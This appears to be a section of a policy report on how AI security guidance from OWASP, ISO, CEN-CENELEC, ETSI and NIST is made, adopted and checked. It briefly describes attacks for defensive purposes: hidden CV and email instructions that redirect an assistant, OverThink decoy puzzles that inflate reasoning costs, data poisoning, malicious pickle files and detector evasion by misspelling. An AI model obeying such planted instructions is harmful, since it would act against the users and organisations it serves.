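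OWASP's status also mattered. Van der Veer told the board that some people involved in the European work had not always taken OWASP seriously, because it isn't an official standards body. He expected that when OWASP submitted its material as a liaison, the material would no longer look like "something that Rob and his team have been preparing". He was describing how much a committee's attention to the same text depends on who submits it.

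The committee also needed help, so an organisation that could offer dozens of AI security experts for free was valuable to it. At the committee's November 2025 meeting, Commission representatives blamed the delays to the AI Act standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

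The liaison allowed OWASP to share the work among more people, but this took time. In July 2024 van der Veer asked the board to leave him out of a new project coordinating OWASP's links with standards bodies, because he was already attending the European and ISO groups and coordinating 50 experts. OWASP has since set up an ISO Liaison Working Group, and it credits 17 people with reviewing the European draft in the summer of 2026. Nine are listed in the United States and two in Nigeria. Neither country has a national member of CEN-CENELEC through which they could comment, so the liaison let in experts whom the process would otherwise have left out. One of the American reviewers works for OpenAI, which shows that large AI companies can use the same route.

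### Redrafting against the clock

The Commission wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025. That February, van der Veer told OWASP's board that the working group had approved its cybersecurity draft and sent it out for consultation on the 7th. He suggested a press release in March about how OWASP's practitioners kept standards practical.

By December the Commission had reviewed the draft and asked for a series of improvements it needed before it could become a harmonised standard. The drafting team then began what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". Some of OWASP's material may have survived, especially with van der Veer in the group. But his February 2025 message concerns the older text, so it is poor evidence for the contents of the version that went to enquiry in May 2026.

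Other AI Act standards were also late. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures, set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement doesn't name. The full working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments". If countries voted in favour at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and leave the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard.

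These measures weaken two of the main protections in the procedure. A working group that receives a finished draft can correct it but has little chance to change the draft's approach. And if comments are held until the next version, a national body that finds an error must either vote against the whole standard or accept the error for now. Small organisations would probably lose the most, because they are less likely to have an expert in the drafting group and depend more on the public enquiry.

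CEN-CENELEC replies that the measures are temporary, that it consulted the official representatives of consumers, workers and small firms, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone in its member countries. It also had a strong practical reason for the measures, since companies can't prepare to follow standards that don't exist. At least one standard, on quality management, didn't use the shortcut and went through a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *EN 18286* (2026).

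On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the EU's AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The drafts are confidential while committees work on them, so the public can't check why the Commission rejected the earlier cybersecurity text or what the drafting team took out.

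### Where prEN 18282 stands

The public in Germany could comment on the draft standard prEN 18282 from 15 May to 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. CEN-CENELEC has scheduled publication for 12 January 2027. After publication, the standard will give companies a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it.

The enquiry on the quality management standard closed on 22 January 2026. About nine months later, on 19 October, the Commission announced the standard's citation, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would reach the Official Journal in the spring of 2027. This is a rough estimate based on one example, and a text with more technical disputes could take longer.

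A spring citation would still come before the rules it supports take effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The first date was originally 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council postponed the rules partly because the standards were late, so the slow committees also delayed the legal protection the standards were meant to support.

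### How the definition of data poisoning changed

CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18282* (2026) cites its sources for many definitions, so readers can trace a threat such as data poisoning from document to document. OWASP's 2023 list defined data poisoning as tampering at any stage of training. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 described an attacker who manipulates "data that the model uses to train to affect the AI system's behaviour". *prEN 18282* adopted ISO's definition and changed the wording to "data used to train the model, affecting the AI system's behaviour".

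The new sentence is easier to read, but it defines poisoning by its result instead of the attacker's purpose. A company that finds and deletes poisoned messages before training might now argue that no poisoning attack occurred, since the model's behaviour never changed. That argument would probably fail because the draft's general definition of an attack includes attempts, but ISO's wording gave no reason to make it.

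The European definition is also broader than OWASP's from 2023 because it includes poisoned data that a system retrieves while running. The draft's list of changes doesn't mention this addition, so it probably came from ISO as well. It covers a real danger but fits poorly in a definition that begins with training data. If an attacker plants an e-mail with hidden instructions and a mail assistant later retrieves it, the attack meets the draft's definitions of both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

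The committee then added a note that data poisoning "can also be referred to" as data manipulation, citing ISO/IEC 19761. That standard is about measuring the size of software, and it uses data manipulation to mean ordinary processing of data, so the note could confuse a reader who looks up the citation. Enquiry comments exist to catch such mistakes. If CEN-CENELEC skips the formal vote, this mistake could stay in the standard until the next version.

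The European draft usefully tightens the definition of model theft by adding that an attacker may copy a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and not only the whole model. The draft cites no source for its definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection, so a reader can't tell whether the committee wrote them or took them from OWASP or someone else.

The draft's table of contents suggests where it may already be out of date. It has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning. All the threats particular to generative AI, including LLMs, share one clause of about a page, and no heading mentions agents. Recruitment is one of the high-risk areas, and a hidden line in a CV that tells a recruiter's software to approve the candidate is a prompt injection. A company that builds such software needs detailed advice on this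 attack at least as much as on poisoning.

Four principles at the start of the draft affect how strict the rest can be. One allows a company to use alternative measures when a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", provided it justifies them in its technical documentation. This is sensible in a young field, because a fixed list of techniques would soon be outdated. But two companies with the same system could adopt very different protections and both follow the standard. The effect of the exception will depend on how critically auditors and authorities read the justifications.

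Most practitioners use "control" for any protective measure, while prEN 18282 reserves it for measures that limit an attack's consequences over time and calls the wider group "measures". Removing the mail assistant's send function would be a control in both senses. An input filter that blocks malicious messages would be a control for OWASP but a preventive measure in the European draft. A crosswalk that matches the two documents by keyword could easily treat the two meanings of "control" as the same.

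### The British and American routes

The UK government took a faster route through ETSI, which turned the government's code of practice into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in about a year. ETSI began with a complete text that the government had already put out for comment. The text consists of general principles, which countries can agree on more easily than detailed tests. The UK had earlier taken its code for connected household devices through ETSI, and researchers have studied how that code changed in the process.

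The government cites OWASP under most of the code's principles, so OWASP's influence is easier to see in the code than in ISO/IEC 27090. But these citations point readers to more advice and don't prove that the principles came from OWASP; least privilege, for example, is decades older.

EN 304 223 gives companies no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the standards that can give it, and by late October 2026 only the one on quality management had been cited in the Official Journal. A supplier could therefore follow a European Standard on AI cybersecurity and still have to show separately that a high-risk system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

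In the United States NIST publishes drafts, collects comments and decides on the final text itself, without a ballot of countries. Three of its projects deal with AI security:

- A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which NIST last revised in March 2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It gives the field a vocabulary, including a category for indirect prompt injection.
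- The Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It mostly describes outcomes for an organisation to reach.
- The control overlays, which NIST proposed in August 2025, adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as a single agent or a group of agents.

The overlays could have the most direct effect on what organisations do. US federal agencies already have to select controls from NIST's catalogue, which includes least privilege. An overlay can specify what least privilege means for an agent that handles mail, so an agency could apply it through a process it already runs. Private companies don't have to follow any of the three.

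Volunteer practitioners also borrow from NIST. OWASP credits one contributor to the AI Exchange with work on NISTIR 8269, an early draft of NIST's taxonomy, and the ATLAS entry on guardrails drew on NIST's work. So when NIST and OWASP use the same term, NIST did not necessarily copy it from OWASP.

### What each process does better

| | OWASP AI Exchange | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
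| Speed | Volunteers can edit it at any time | About four years | Nearly four years from the Commission's request to planned publication |
| Who can take part | Anyone can propose an edit | National bodies and their experts, with outside comments at enquiry | The same, plus liaison organisations such as OWASP |
| Who approves it | The project's leaders and authors | National bodies, by vote | National bodies, by vote, after a Commission review |
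| Legal force | None | None on its own | Presumption of conformity, if cited in the Official Journal |
| Price | Free | €233.60 for the final draft in Germany | €149.80 for the enquiry draft in Germany |

Volunteers can update the Exchange much faster than a formal standard can be revised. One contributor has already added a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face to the Exchange's advice on sandboxing agents, while an addition to ISO/IEC 27090 would need a new edition or an amendment. *AI security standard 27090*, a post on ISO27001security's site, attributes the slowness of the standards process to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on something worthwhile. Slow revision also helps companies that have to train staff and sign contracts around a document, because the text stays the same for a few years.

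Openness is harder to judge. Anyone can read the Exchange and see who contributed, whereas the European committee works in confidence. But an open invitation mostly attracts people with spare time or a supportive employer, and the Exchange's contributors come largely from security and technology firms. The European committee includes representatives of consumers, trade unions and small businesses, who are unlikely to contribute to a technical project on GitHub. This gives them a say in a standard that may affect people who will never use the software, such as job applicants.

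The formal process is more accountable than the Exchange in some ways. National bodies vote, the working group has to address their comments, and for an AI Act standard the Commission checks the text against the law. That check caught problems in a draft that the working group had approved. Nobody has a comparable duty to review the Exchange. But a reader who finds a mistake there can propose a correction the same day and follow what happens to it, which readers of a paid standard cannot do. A vote shows only that countries accept a text, and neither process requires anyone to test whether a recommended control works.

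The clearest advantage of a harmonised standard is its legal force, which also makes its price a bigger problem. A few hundred euros is little for a bank but may deter a student, a journalist or a small open-source project, and people affected by a high-risk system have an interest in reading the rules too. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards, ruling that they form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. That reasoning should help people get free access to prEN 18282 once the Official Journal cites it. It doesn't apply to ISO/IEC 27090, which the Journal doesn't cite, so developers who can't afford that standard will have to rely on the Exchange and guess which parts of its guidance the committee kept.

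## What organisations deploy, and how much of it guidance explains

Most widely used AI agents now have limits on what they can access and ask the user to approve risky actions. OWASP recommended both controls in 2023, but software engineers were using permissions and confirmation prompts long before anyone wrote guidance on language models. Researchers have counted the controls in products, and companies have reported in surveys which ones they use. Hardly anyone has studied why companies adopted particular controls, so it is hard to tell how much the guidance influenced them.

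### Controls in 21 agent products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 21 agent systems in wide use by April 2026, such as Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT, and 26 security tools for agents. It draws on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Two researchers independently categorised a random fifth of the material and settled on five kinds of control. One then categorised the rest, and the other made spot checks.

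| Control | Agent systems (of 21) | Security tools (of 26) | What it could mean for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | 16 | 6 | It can read the inbox but has no send function |
| Approval while running | 15 | 4 | The employee confirms each message |
| Written policies | 14 | 8 | A rule forbids forwarding confidential files |
| Trust labels | 0 | 0 | The system marks outside messages as untrusted and restricts what they can trigger |
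| Intent anchoring | 0 | 0 | The system checks each action against the employee's original request |

The figure for written policies is probably too high. The detailed list has 14 policy mechanisms, but three belong to Claude Code and two to Cursor, so they come from only 11 of the 21 systems. Wang and colleagues also report that five of the 14 rely on the model alone for enforcement. These are rules written in plain language, which the model may not follow.

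The zeros partly reflect the researchers' decision to count only controls that involve a person in some way. A product's automatic injection filter, for example, would not appear in the table. Salesforce's agent platform attaches internal labels to data, but the researchers left these out because users never see them. The absence of trust labels that users can set is still notable, because the strict rule that a model's privileges should drop when it reads a stranger's text depends on the system identifying whose text it is.

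Documentation shows that a control is available, but customers can loosen it. Many products offer an "always allow" button, and each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking. Wang and colleagues found only two systems, Cursor's administrator settings and OpenClaw, that allow those permissions to be narrowed again. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI also have modes that skip approval altogether.

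### Controls in code and in rule files

Source code shows more directly than documentation which controls a project has. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code, settings and tests of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub, and recorded a control only if a specific file contained it. At least 143 projects (91%) had some approval or authorisation, 107 (68%) had sandboxing or other isolation, and 102 (65%) had permission rules. At least 99 (63%) had ways to manage or hide secrets such as passwords.

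These controls often cover only some of the ways an agent can take an action. Nearly all the projects gave the agent several ways to do similar things, such as a dedicated tool, a browser or system commands. A developer might add an approval step to the mail assistant's send tool and forget that the assistant can also send mail with a system command. The researchers recorded whether a control was present, which doesn't show that it works or that users leave it on.

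Research prototypes have far fewer controls than products. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveys 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents that do security work, and finds guardrails in 13% of the systems and a point for human review in 13%. Academics often build a prototype to show that an agent can do a task, whereas a product's maker has to answer to customers if the agent deletes their files.

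Developers also write their own security rules, but most of these have no built-in control that can enforce them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers give instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model picked out 870 security rules and compared them with Claude Code's built-in controls, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a control that could enforce them, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can block the command in "Do not run rails credentials", but "Never commit secrets or tokens" needs an extra tool because no built-in control can inspect a code change for passwords.

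Yan's method found about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, so the share could differ among the rules it missed. The result also affects how to read surveys, because a company can truthfully answer that it has a rule against agents leaking passwords when the rule is only a written instruction that the model usually follows.

### The problems developers describe

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied what goes wrong in AI projects from the developers' side. They collected more than two million discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and trained a classifier that identified 312,868 as related to security. They read a sample of 753 and identified 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. A discussion could fall into several categories.

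| Area | Issues recorded | Solutions recorded | Most common group of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | Incompatible files, frameworks or hardware (325) |
| External tools | 339 | 289 | Untrusted or outdated packages (201) |
| Model | 164 | 33 | Insecure or uncontrolled output (101) |
| Data | 77 | 6 | Exposure of private data (48) |

Attacks through a model's input, including prompt injection, belong to a group with only 63 mentions. OWASP could still be right to rank prompt injection first. The discussions date from January 2025 or earlier, before many companies used agents. Developers also tend to report problems they can see, such as crashes, and a poisoned model may behave normally for months.

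Nguyen and colleagues say that existing frameworks overlook two of the common problems, incompatible components and unsafe use of pickle files. The first omission is largely due to a difference in scope. The researchers count accidents that make a system unavailable, such as a crash caused by the wrong file type, as security issues, but a list of attacks has little reason to include them.

Pickle files are a stronger example. Pickle is a Python format for saving data, including models, and opening one of its files can run code hidden inside. Unsafe loading of files came up 85 times in the sample. OWASP's entry on supply chains covers malicious model files in general, but developers in these discussions specifically recommended using the safetensors format instead, which stores a model's numbers without executable code.

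The study also shows why some of OWASP's advice is hard to follow. OWASP recommends vetting models and data before use, and one developer found links to malicious and phishing sites in a dataset. A developer can read a program's source code, but a model consists of numbers that don't reveal how it will respond to every input. Automated checks also make mistakes. Other developers complained that a scanner had flagged a harmless model from Mozilla, and that misspelled words could get past a prompt-injection detector. A company can check who published a model and what file format it uses, but this wouldn't reveal hidden behaviour trained into it.

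### Resource abuse and the missing defences

Guidance can also be ahead of research. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) coded 120 studies of language models that companies offer as cloud services. OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, all list resource abuse as a threat, but none of the 50 studies that proposed defences targeted it. Only five of the 120 studies dealt with availability and cost, even though the researchers ran extra searches for that topic.

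One of those studies describes an attack called OverThink. The attacker hides decoy puzzles in a web page that an application retrieves, and the model works through them before it answers the user's question. The answer stays the same, but in one test it took up to 46 times as long. Providers charge for the text a model generates, including its hidden reasoning, so the application's developer pays for the extra reasoning.

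Companies may still have protections that are not among the 50 defences, because those come from research papers and a company can set a spending limit without relying on research. Zhou and colleagues include rate limits in their description of a model service. But a limit on the number of requests won't stop one very expensive request. A cap on the text generated per request would, though it might cut off some legitimate long tasks.

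The review also shows that a company's choice of controls depends on who runs the model. Customers could deploy only 20 of the 50 defences themselves. The other 30 require the provider to change the model or the systems that run it, so a company that rents its model can't adopt them, regardless of what guidance its security team has read.

### What companies tell surveys

Surveys reach companies whose systems researchers can't inspect, but the answers depend on who is asked and how. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online in September and November 2025. It asked which frameworks most influence how they govern AI agents, and respondents could evidently choose more than one. HIPAA, the American law on health data, was named by 43%, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework by 37%, and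 SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which are general tools for auditing and managing security, by 34%.

OWASP and ATLAS are not among the three answers the CSA announced. They may have ranked lower, or the questionnaire may not have offered them. The word "govern" also steers respondents towards laws and management frameworks. A compliance officer might name HIPAA while an engineer in the same company uses OWASP's list to decide what an agent may do.

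The answers still suggest that many companies extend the rules they already have. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) draws the same conclusion about organisations that lack a security strategy for agents. Old frameworks can leave gaps around unapproved AI use. In the survey, 54% of respondents reported between 1 and 100 unapproved agents in their organisation. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) compared five governance frameworks, including NIST's and ISO 27001, and found that none covered unapproved AI use in enough practical detail for public bodies.

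Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the CSA's analysts interpreted the answers. The survey still has some value, but its results on how often agents exceed their permissions deserve less trust than its ranking of HIPAA above NIST, because Zenity gains more if companies believe such violations are common. The CSA reports that 53% of respondents said violations happened occasionally or sometimes, but Zenity's chief executive said they were routine for "9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone who didn't answer "never".

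A vendor's survey can show that some companies have a problem, and can track changes if the vendor asks similar people the same question each year. It is poor evidence for the share of all companies affected, because people who worry about agents may be more likely to respond. Even with a random sample of 445, the margin of error would be almost five percentage points, more than the gap between NIST's framework and SOC 2 or ISO 27001.

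Pynt, another security vendor, says in its *genai application security report overview* that it didn't tell respondents it had commissioned the survey, which reduces the temptation to please the sponsor. But Pynt still wrote up the results, and it claims that organisations which haven't adopted AI are "being left behind", which a survey of adoption can't show.

Question wording also makes surveys about controls hard to interpret. TechInformed reports that in a survey by the security company Check Point, 17% of organisations had broadly deployed runtime controls "such as input validation, output filtering and tool-use authorization". A company that filters output everywhere but never restricts tools could answer yes or no. Asking about each control separately would show whether companies buy filters more readily than they remove permissions. The survey also found that 56% had no formal process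 for testing the security of generative AI applications, or tested them only occasionally.

Informal polls are weaker still. In Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, 169 people chose the risks that most concerned them for the immediate future. Insecure output handling came first with 40%, while prompt injection got 13% and excessive agency 9%. These results differ greatly from OWASP's latest ranking, but the poll used the names from the 2023 edition, and the participants weren't selected to represent the field. The poll mainly shows that the result of an expert vote can vary widely with who takes part.

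### Insurance as a way to enforce controls

An insurer could make guidance harder to ignore by requiring certain controls before it sells a policy, charging less to companies that have them, or rejecting a claim from a company that misdescribed its security. Card companies similarly used contracts to spread secure-coding rules among shops.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats, many of them from OWASP and MITRE, with 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements that advertise AI cover, six older kinds of policy, and six actual or expected sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged whether public materials claimed to cover the threat, excluded it or were unclear.

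| Public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover the threat | 243 | 53% |
| Unclear | 127 | 28% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 20% |
| No position, or not enough evidence | 969 | |

The researchers describe the 53% as an upper limit, and it doesn't show that a typical company is insured for half of these threats. They mostly read marketing materials, not contracts, and the figure depends on which products they included. A start-up's AI policy counts as one item, and so does a set of standard exclusions from Verisk that many American insurers can adopt. Those exclusions took effect in January 2026, so some companies may have lost cover under a general liability policy without buying a replacement.

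It is mostly unclear whether insurance covers attacks that run up a victim's AI bill, so a company can't assume that insurance will make up for missing technical limits. Insurers also take no clear position on agents with what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Leung and colleagues advise companies to remove one of the three before relying on insurance.

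Leung and colleagues say that insurers already cite OWASP's and MITRE's catalogues as evidence when they assess customers. The closest thing to enforcement is a policy from the insurer AIUC, which ties its cover to an audit called AIUC-1. But an insurer can cite a catalogue without requiring any particular control. Asking applicants whether they follow OWASP will change little. A more specific question, such as whether any agent can send mail without approval, might prompt them to check.

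Insurers also lack the claims data to tell which controls are worth requiring. Two of the specialist firms, AIUC and Armilla, had sold AI cover for less than two years when the study appeared. A companion study by the same group matched the threats to 3,054 public incidents and found little relation between how often a threat occurred and how many products covered it. Seven products covered model drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), which had no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. For now, an insurer's list of required controls would probably rest on the same expert opinion as the guidance.

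### Where a control comes from

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) states as background that organisations use OWASP's list to decide which risks get a control, a test case or an audit line. That is plausible, and some surely do, but it is much harder to show that an organisation adopted any particular control because of the list.

Inspecting a control can't show why an organisation adopted it. A company's mail assistant might ask the employee before sending anything because the security manager read OWASP's advice, because an engineer applied least privilege out of habit, because the agent platform asks by default, or because a bank that buys the company's services insisted on it in a security questionnaire. The assistant would look the same in every case. These influences can also combine. If the bank copied its questions from OWASP,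 then OWASP's advice led to the control even though nobody at the company had read it.

Wang and colleagues say that the makers of the 21 agent systems "independently converged" on human approval and limits, and they treat this as a natural experiment, but they didn't test whether the decisions were independent. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub make at least three of the systems, and OpenAI and Google make at least two each. Engineers can also study their competitors' products. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both build their sandboxes on Seatbelt, a feature of Apple's operating system, so part of the similarity comes from using the same ready-made tool. SecureClaw, one of the 26 security tools, describes itself as aligned with OWASP, which is a direct sign of influence.

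The open-source study can't settle the question either. Dai and colleagues chose which safeguards to look for partly from OWASP's guidance, but finding those safeguards in most projects doesn't show that the developers had read that guidance.

A better study would use a change in the OWASP list, such as the move of unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth in August 2026. Researchers could check whether companies that use the list then added more caps on AI spending than similar companies that don't use it. Spending caps are a good choice because few of the other nine risks call for them, whereas least privilege helps against many. The figures here are invented.

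| Companies with a spending cap | Before the new edition | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use OWASP's list | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Don't use the list | 28% | 38% | +10 points |

The second group shows what might have happened anyway, perhaps because of rising bills or a widely reported attack. Subtracting its 10 points leaves an estimated effect of 5 points. This estimate is sound only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, so researchers should check whether they changed at the same rate in earlier years. They should also exclude caps that a platform switched on for everyone, and ask whether a customer had demanded a cap.

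Such a study would have to be large. If each group had 445 different respondents in each round, the margin of error on the 5-point effect would be about 9 points, so the result could easily be chance. Following the same companies over time would usually reduce that margin.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI guidance. Code repositories keep dated versions, whereas survey researchers can't go back to July 2026 to ask companies what they had then. Dai and colleagues recorded the exact version of each of the 157 projects they studied, which they had selected by popularity in May, before OWASP released the new edition. Someone could return to those projects in 2027, see which have added spending caps, and check whether the developers' discussions mention OWASP, a customer or an unexpectedly large bill.

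## How the quality of guidance is checked, and what evidence stands behind its controls

Readers can rely more on security advice when it is clear enough to follow, has been reviewed, and recommends a control that reduces harm. Most published guidance on AI has had some kind of review, but its wording is often too general to act on, and hardly any of its controls are supported by evidence from real losses.

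Advice can pass the first two checks and fail the third. For many years, organisations made their staff change passwords every few months. The rule was clear, and it passed many policy reviews and audits. But people who must keep changing passwords tend to make small, predictable changes, such as raising the number at the end, so a thief who has an old password can often guess the next one. In 2017 NIST advised against routine changes. Its 2025 guidelines prohibit them, and require a new password when there is evidence that someone has obtained the old one.

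### Practices, outcomes and principles

The most detailed work on clarity concerns the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning connected devices such as door locks and cameras. *Security Best Practices* (Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) separates three things that guidance often mixes up. An outcome is a goal, a practice is a specific means of reaching one, and a principle is a general rule that experience has shown to improve security. For the mail assistant, "keep confidential mail inside the company" is an outcome, "install the extension that can only read mail" is a practice, and least privilege is a principle. The paper calls a practice actionable when its intended readers can carry it out without guesswork, so the same sentence may be actionable for a security expert but not for a product manager.

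The researchers first tried to assign each item of advice directly to a category, but two coders agreed on only 30% to 40% of the test items. They then wrote a tree of 11 yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the item is unambiguous and reasonably focused, and an item that fails goes straight into the category "not useful". Later questions cover whether the item is mainly about a goal or how to reach it, whether it names a technique, tool or specific rule, and whether it describes or implies steps to take. Only an item with steps can count as actionable. The last questions sort the actionable items by who could carry them out.

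"Encrypt stored passwords" fails the question about steps. The researchers suggest naming a particular encryption algorithm and mode, which would make the advice actionable but still poor. Specialists generally recommend that companies store passwords as salted hashes, which have no key that a thief could steal to recover them all. The method can't detect this problem because it classifies advice by its form and doesn't assess its technical quality.

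Three coders using the tree agreed on an average of 73% of the 20 items in a final test set. Neighbouring categories of practice counted as agreement, and a coder could pick two categories when unsure. One of the coders then coded the whole collection of 1,013 items, which the UK government had gathered from 69 documents by 49 organisations. Only 320 items (32%) were actionable. Another 259 (26%) were "not useful", more than half of them because they mixed several topics.

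The share depends heavily on the categories. Bellman and van Oorschot (2020) classified 91% of the items as outcomes in *Best Practices for IoT Security*, a preliminary analysis of almost the same collection. They later replaced their method, but even the more generous count it produced leaves about two-thirds of the items without usable instructions.

Advice without steps can still be useful. An experienced engineer can often fill in the details, and Barrera and colleagues accept that advice stating only an outcome can serve such readers well if someone can verify that outcome. For example, "The assistant must have no way to send mail" contains no steps, but an auditor can test it and the developer can choose how to achieve it.

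The coders also judged the advice on behalf of its readers. Barrera and colleagues cite a user study by Redmiles and others in which ordinary people considered most security advice actionable but couldn't tell which to follow first. A ranked list such as OWASP's might solve that problem, but clearer instructions wouldn't.

### From the UK guidelines to ETSI

A follow-up paper, *Systematic Analysis and Comparison of Security Advice as Datasets* (Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022), applied the same questions to the UK government's 13 guidelines for connected devices and to the ETSI document developed from them.

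| Advice | Items | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| UK guidelines, each taken whole | 13 | 1 (7.7%) |
| UK guidelines, split into separate topics | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| ETSI provisions | 67 | 29 (43.3%) |

About half of the improvement came from splitting guidelines that covered several topics, which raised the actionable share from 7.7% to 25% without adding any advice. The UK guideline on software updates, for example, deals with secure updates, their timing, interruptions to the device, the end of support, and devices that cannot be updated. The researchers attribute much of the remaining improvement to ETSI's greater technical detail.

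Both documents say they focus on outcomes so that manufacturers can choose their own methods, which makes a low score less of a failure. But the UK guidelines also promise "practical steps", and ETSI promises "technical controls". For details, both refer readers to other publications, including the collection of 1,013 items, in which a manufacturer has to find the relevant third.

The UK's AI code later went through ETSI in the same way and became EN 304 223. A similar count would show whether the standard is more specific than the code.

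### How specific the AI guidance is

In *Designing Secure AI-based Systems* (2024), Schneider, Saha and colleagues looked for advice on how to build an AI component securely into a larger system. They listed 20 organisations that practitioners often consult, including OWASP, MITRE, NIST and the NCSC, and picked 42 documents whose titles and descriptions looked relevant, but none of these contained the architectural guidance they wanted.

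That result partly reflects how they searched. They picked no OWASP document, although OWASP's 2023 list already recommended limiting what a model can access and asking users to approve risky actions, both of which are system design decisions. Much of the guidance on agents also appeared after their study.

Academic papers gave them a little more, with 16 guidelines from the three articles that qualified out of 1,161. One recommends a switch that turns an AI component's actions into suggestions for the user to review, which would suit the mail assistant. Only one of the 16 guidelines appeared in more than one article, so there was little agreement among researchers either.

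OWASP calls the mitigations in its 2026 list "actionable", in a statement that ReversingLabs quotes, and addresses them to readers ranging from developers to chief information security officers. The same advice can hardly be actionable for all of them by Barrera and colleagues' definition, because a developer needs to know which setting to change and a security chief has to decide who will be responsible for changing it.

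The table applies the coding questions to six of the 2026 mitigations, only as an illustration. The wording comes from short summaries by the software company Superblocks, Real Python and Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP's full entries have room for more detail and could score better.

| Mitigation | Likely category | A more specific version for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input segmentation | Incompletely specified practice | Pass each outside message to the model in a separate field that records the sender |
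| Least-privilege tool access | Design principle | Install the extension that can read mail but not send it |
| Human approval of consequential actions | Incompletely specified practice, or a practice for an IT specialist | Show the employee the full message and its recipients, and send it only after a click |
| Guardrails | Incompletely specified practice | Name the filter, its threshold and what happens to a blocked message |
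| Output validation | Incompletely specified practice | Reject any message to an address outside the company's approved list |
| Verifying claims before anything acts on them | Outcome | Check a meeting's date against the original message before adding it to the calendar |

Human approval is the only one of the six that could count as actionable. One coder might say it implies an obvious step, while another might object that it doesn't define "consequential". The researchers' rules allow both codes in such a case and then count the item as actionable.

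More specific advice fits fewer systems. A company whose staff write to new customers every day can't use a short list of approved addresses. A publisher can keep the general advice and add examples for common kinds of application below it, as OWASP did when it described a read-only mail extension.

### What reviewers check before publication

An instruction can be precise and still wrong, so someone other than its author should review it. The main publishers have very different review procedures.

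| Publisher | What happens before publication | Who decides | Must anyone prove that a control works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Volunteers propose, vote on and edit entries; in 2026 the project also counted incidents | The project's voters and leaders | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE's team assesses proposals from outsiders and member companies | MITRE | No; its maturity levels grade attacks, not mitigations |
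| NIST guidance | NIST issues a draft and collects public comments | NIST | No |
| ISO/IEC standards | Experts write drafts, and national bodies comment and vote | National bodies | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance research notes, 2026 | The notes state that AI helped make them and that they have not had the Alliance's official review | Not the official review process | No |

Reviewers may ask for evidence, and many contributors know from experience what has worked for them. But a mitigation can pass any of these procedures if the reviewers find it sensible. This kind of review is good at finding unclear definitions, missing threats and impractical advice, but it would probably have approved forced password changes.

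OWASP's incident data is evidence of which risks occur, but not of whether the controls work. To judge the controls, OWASP would also need to know which ones each victim had in place, and how often companies with the same controls avoided an incident.

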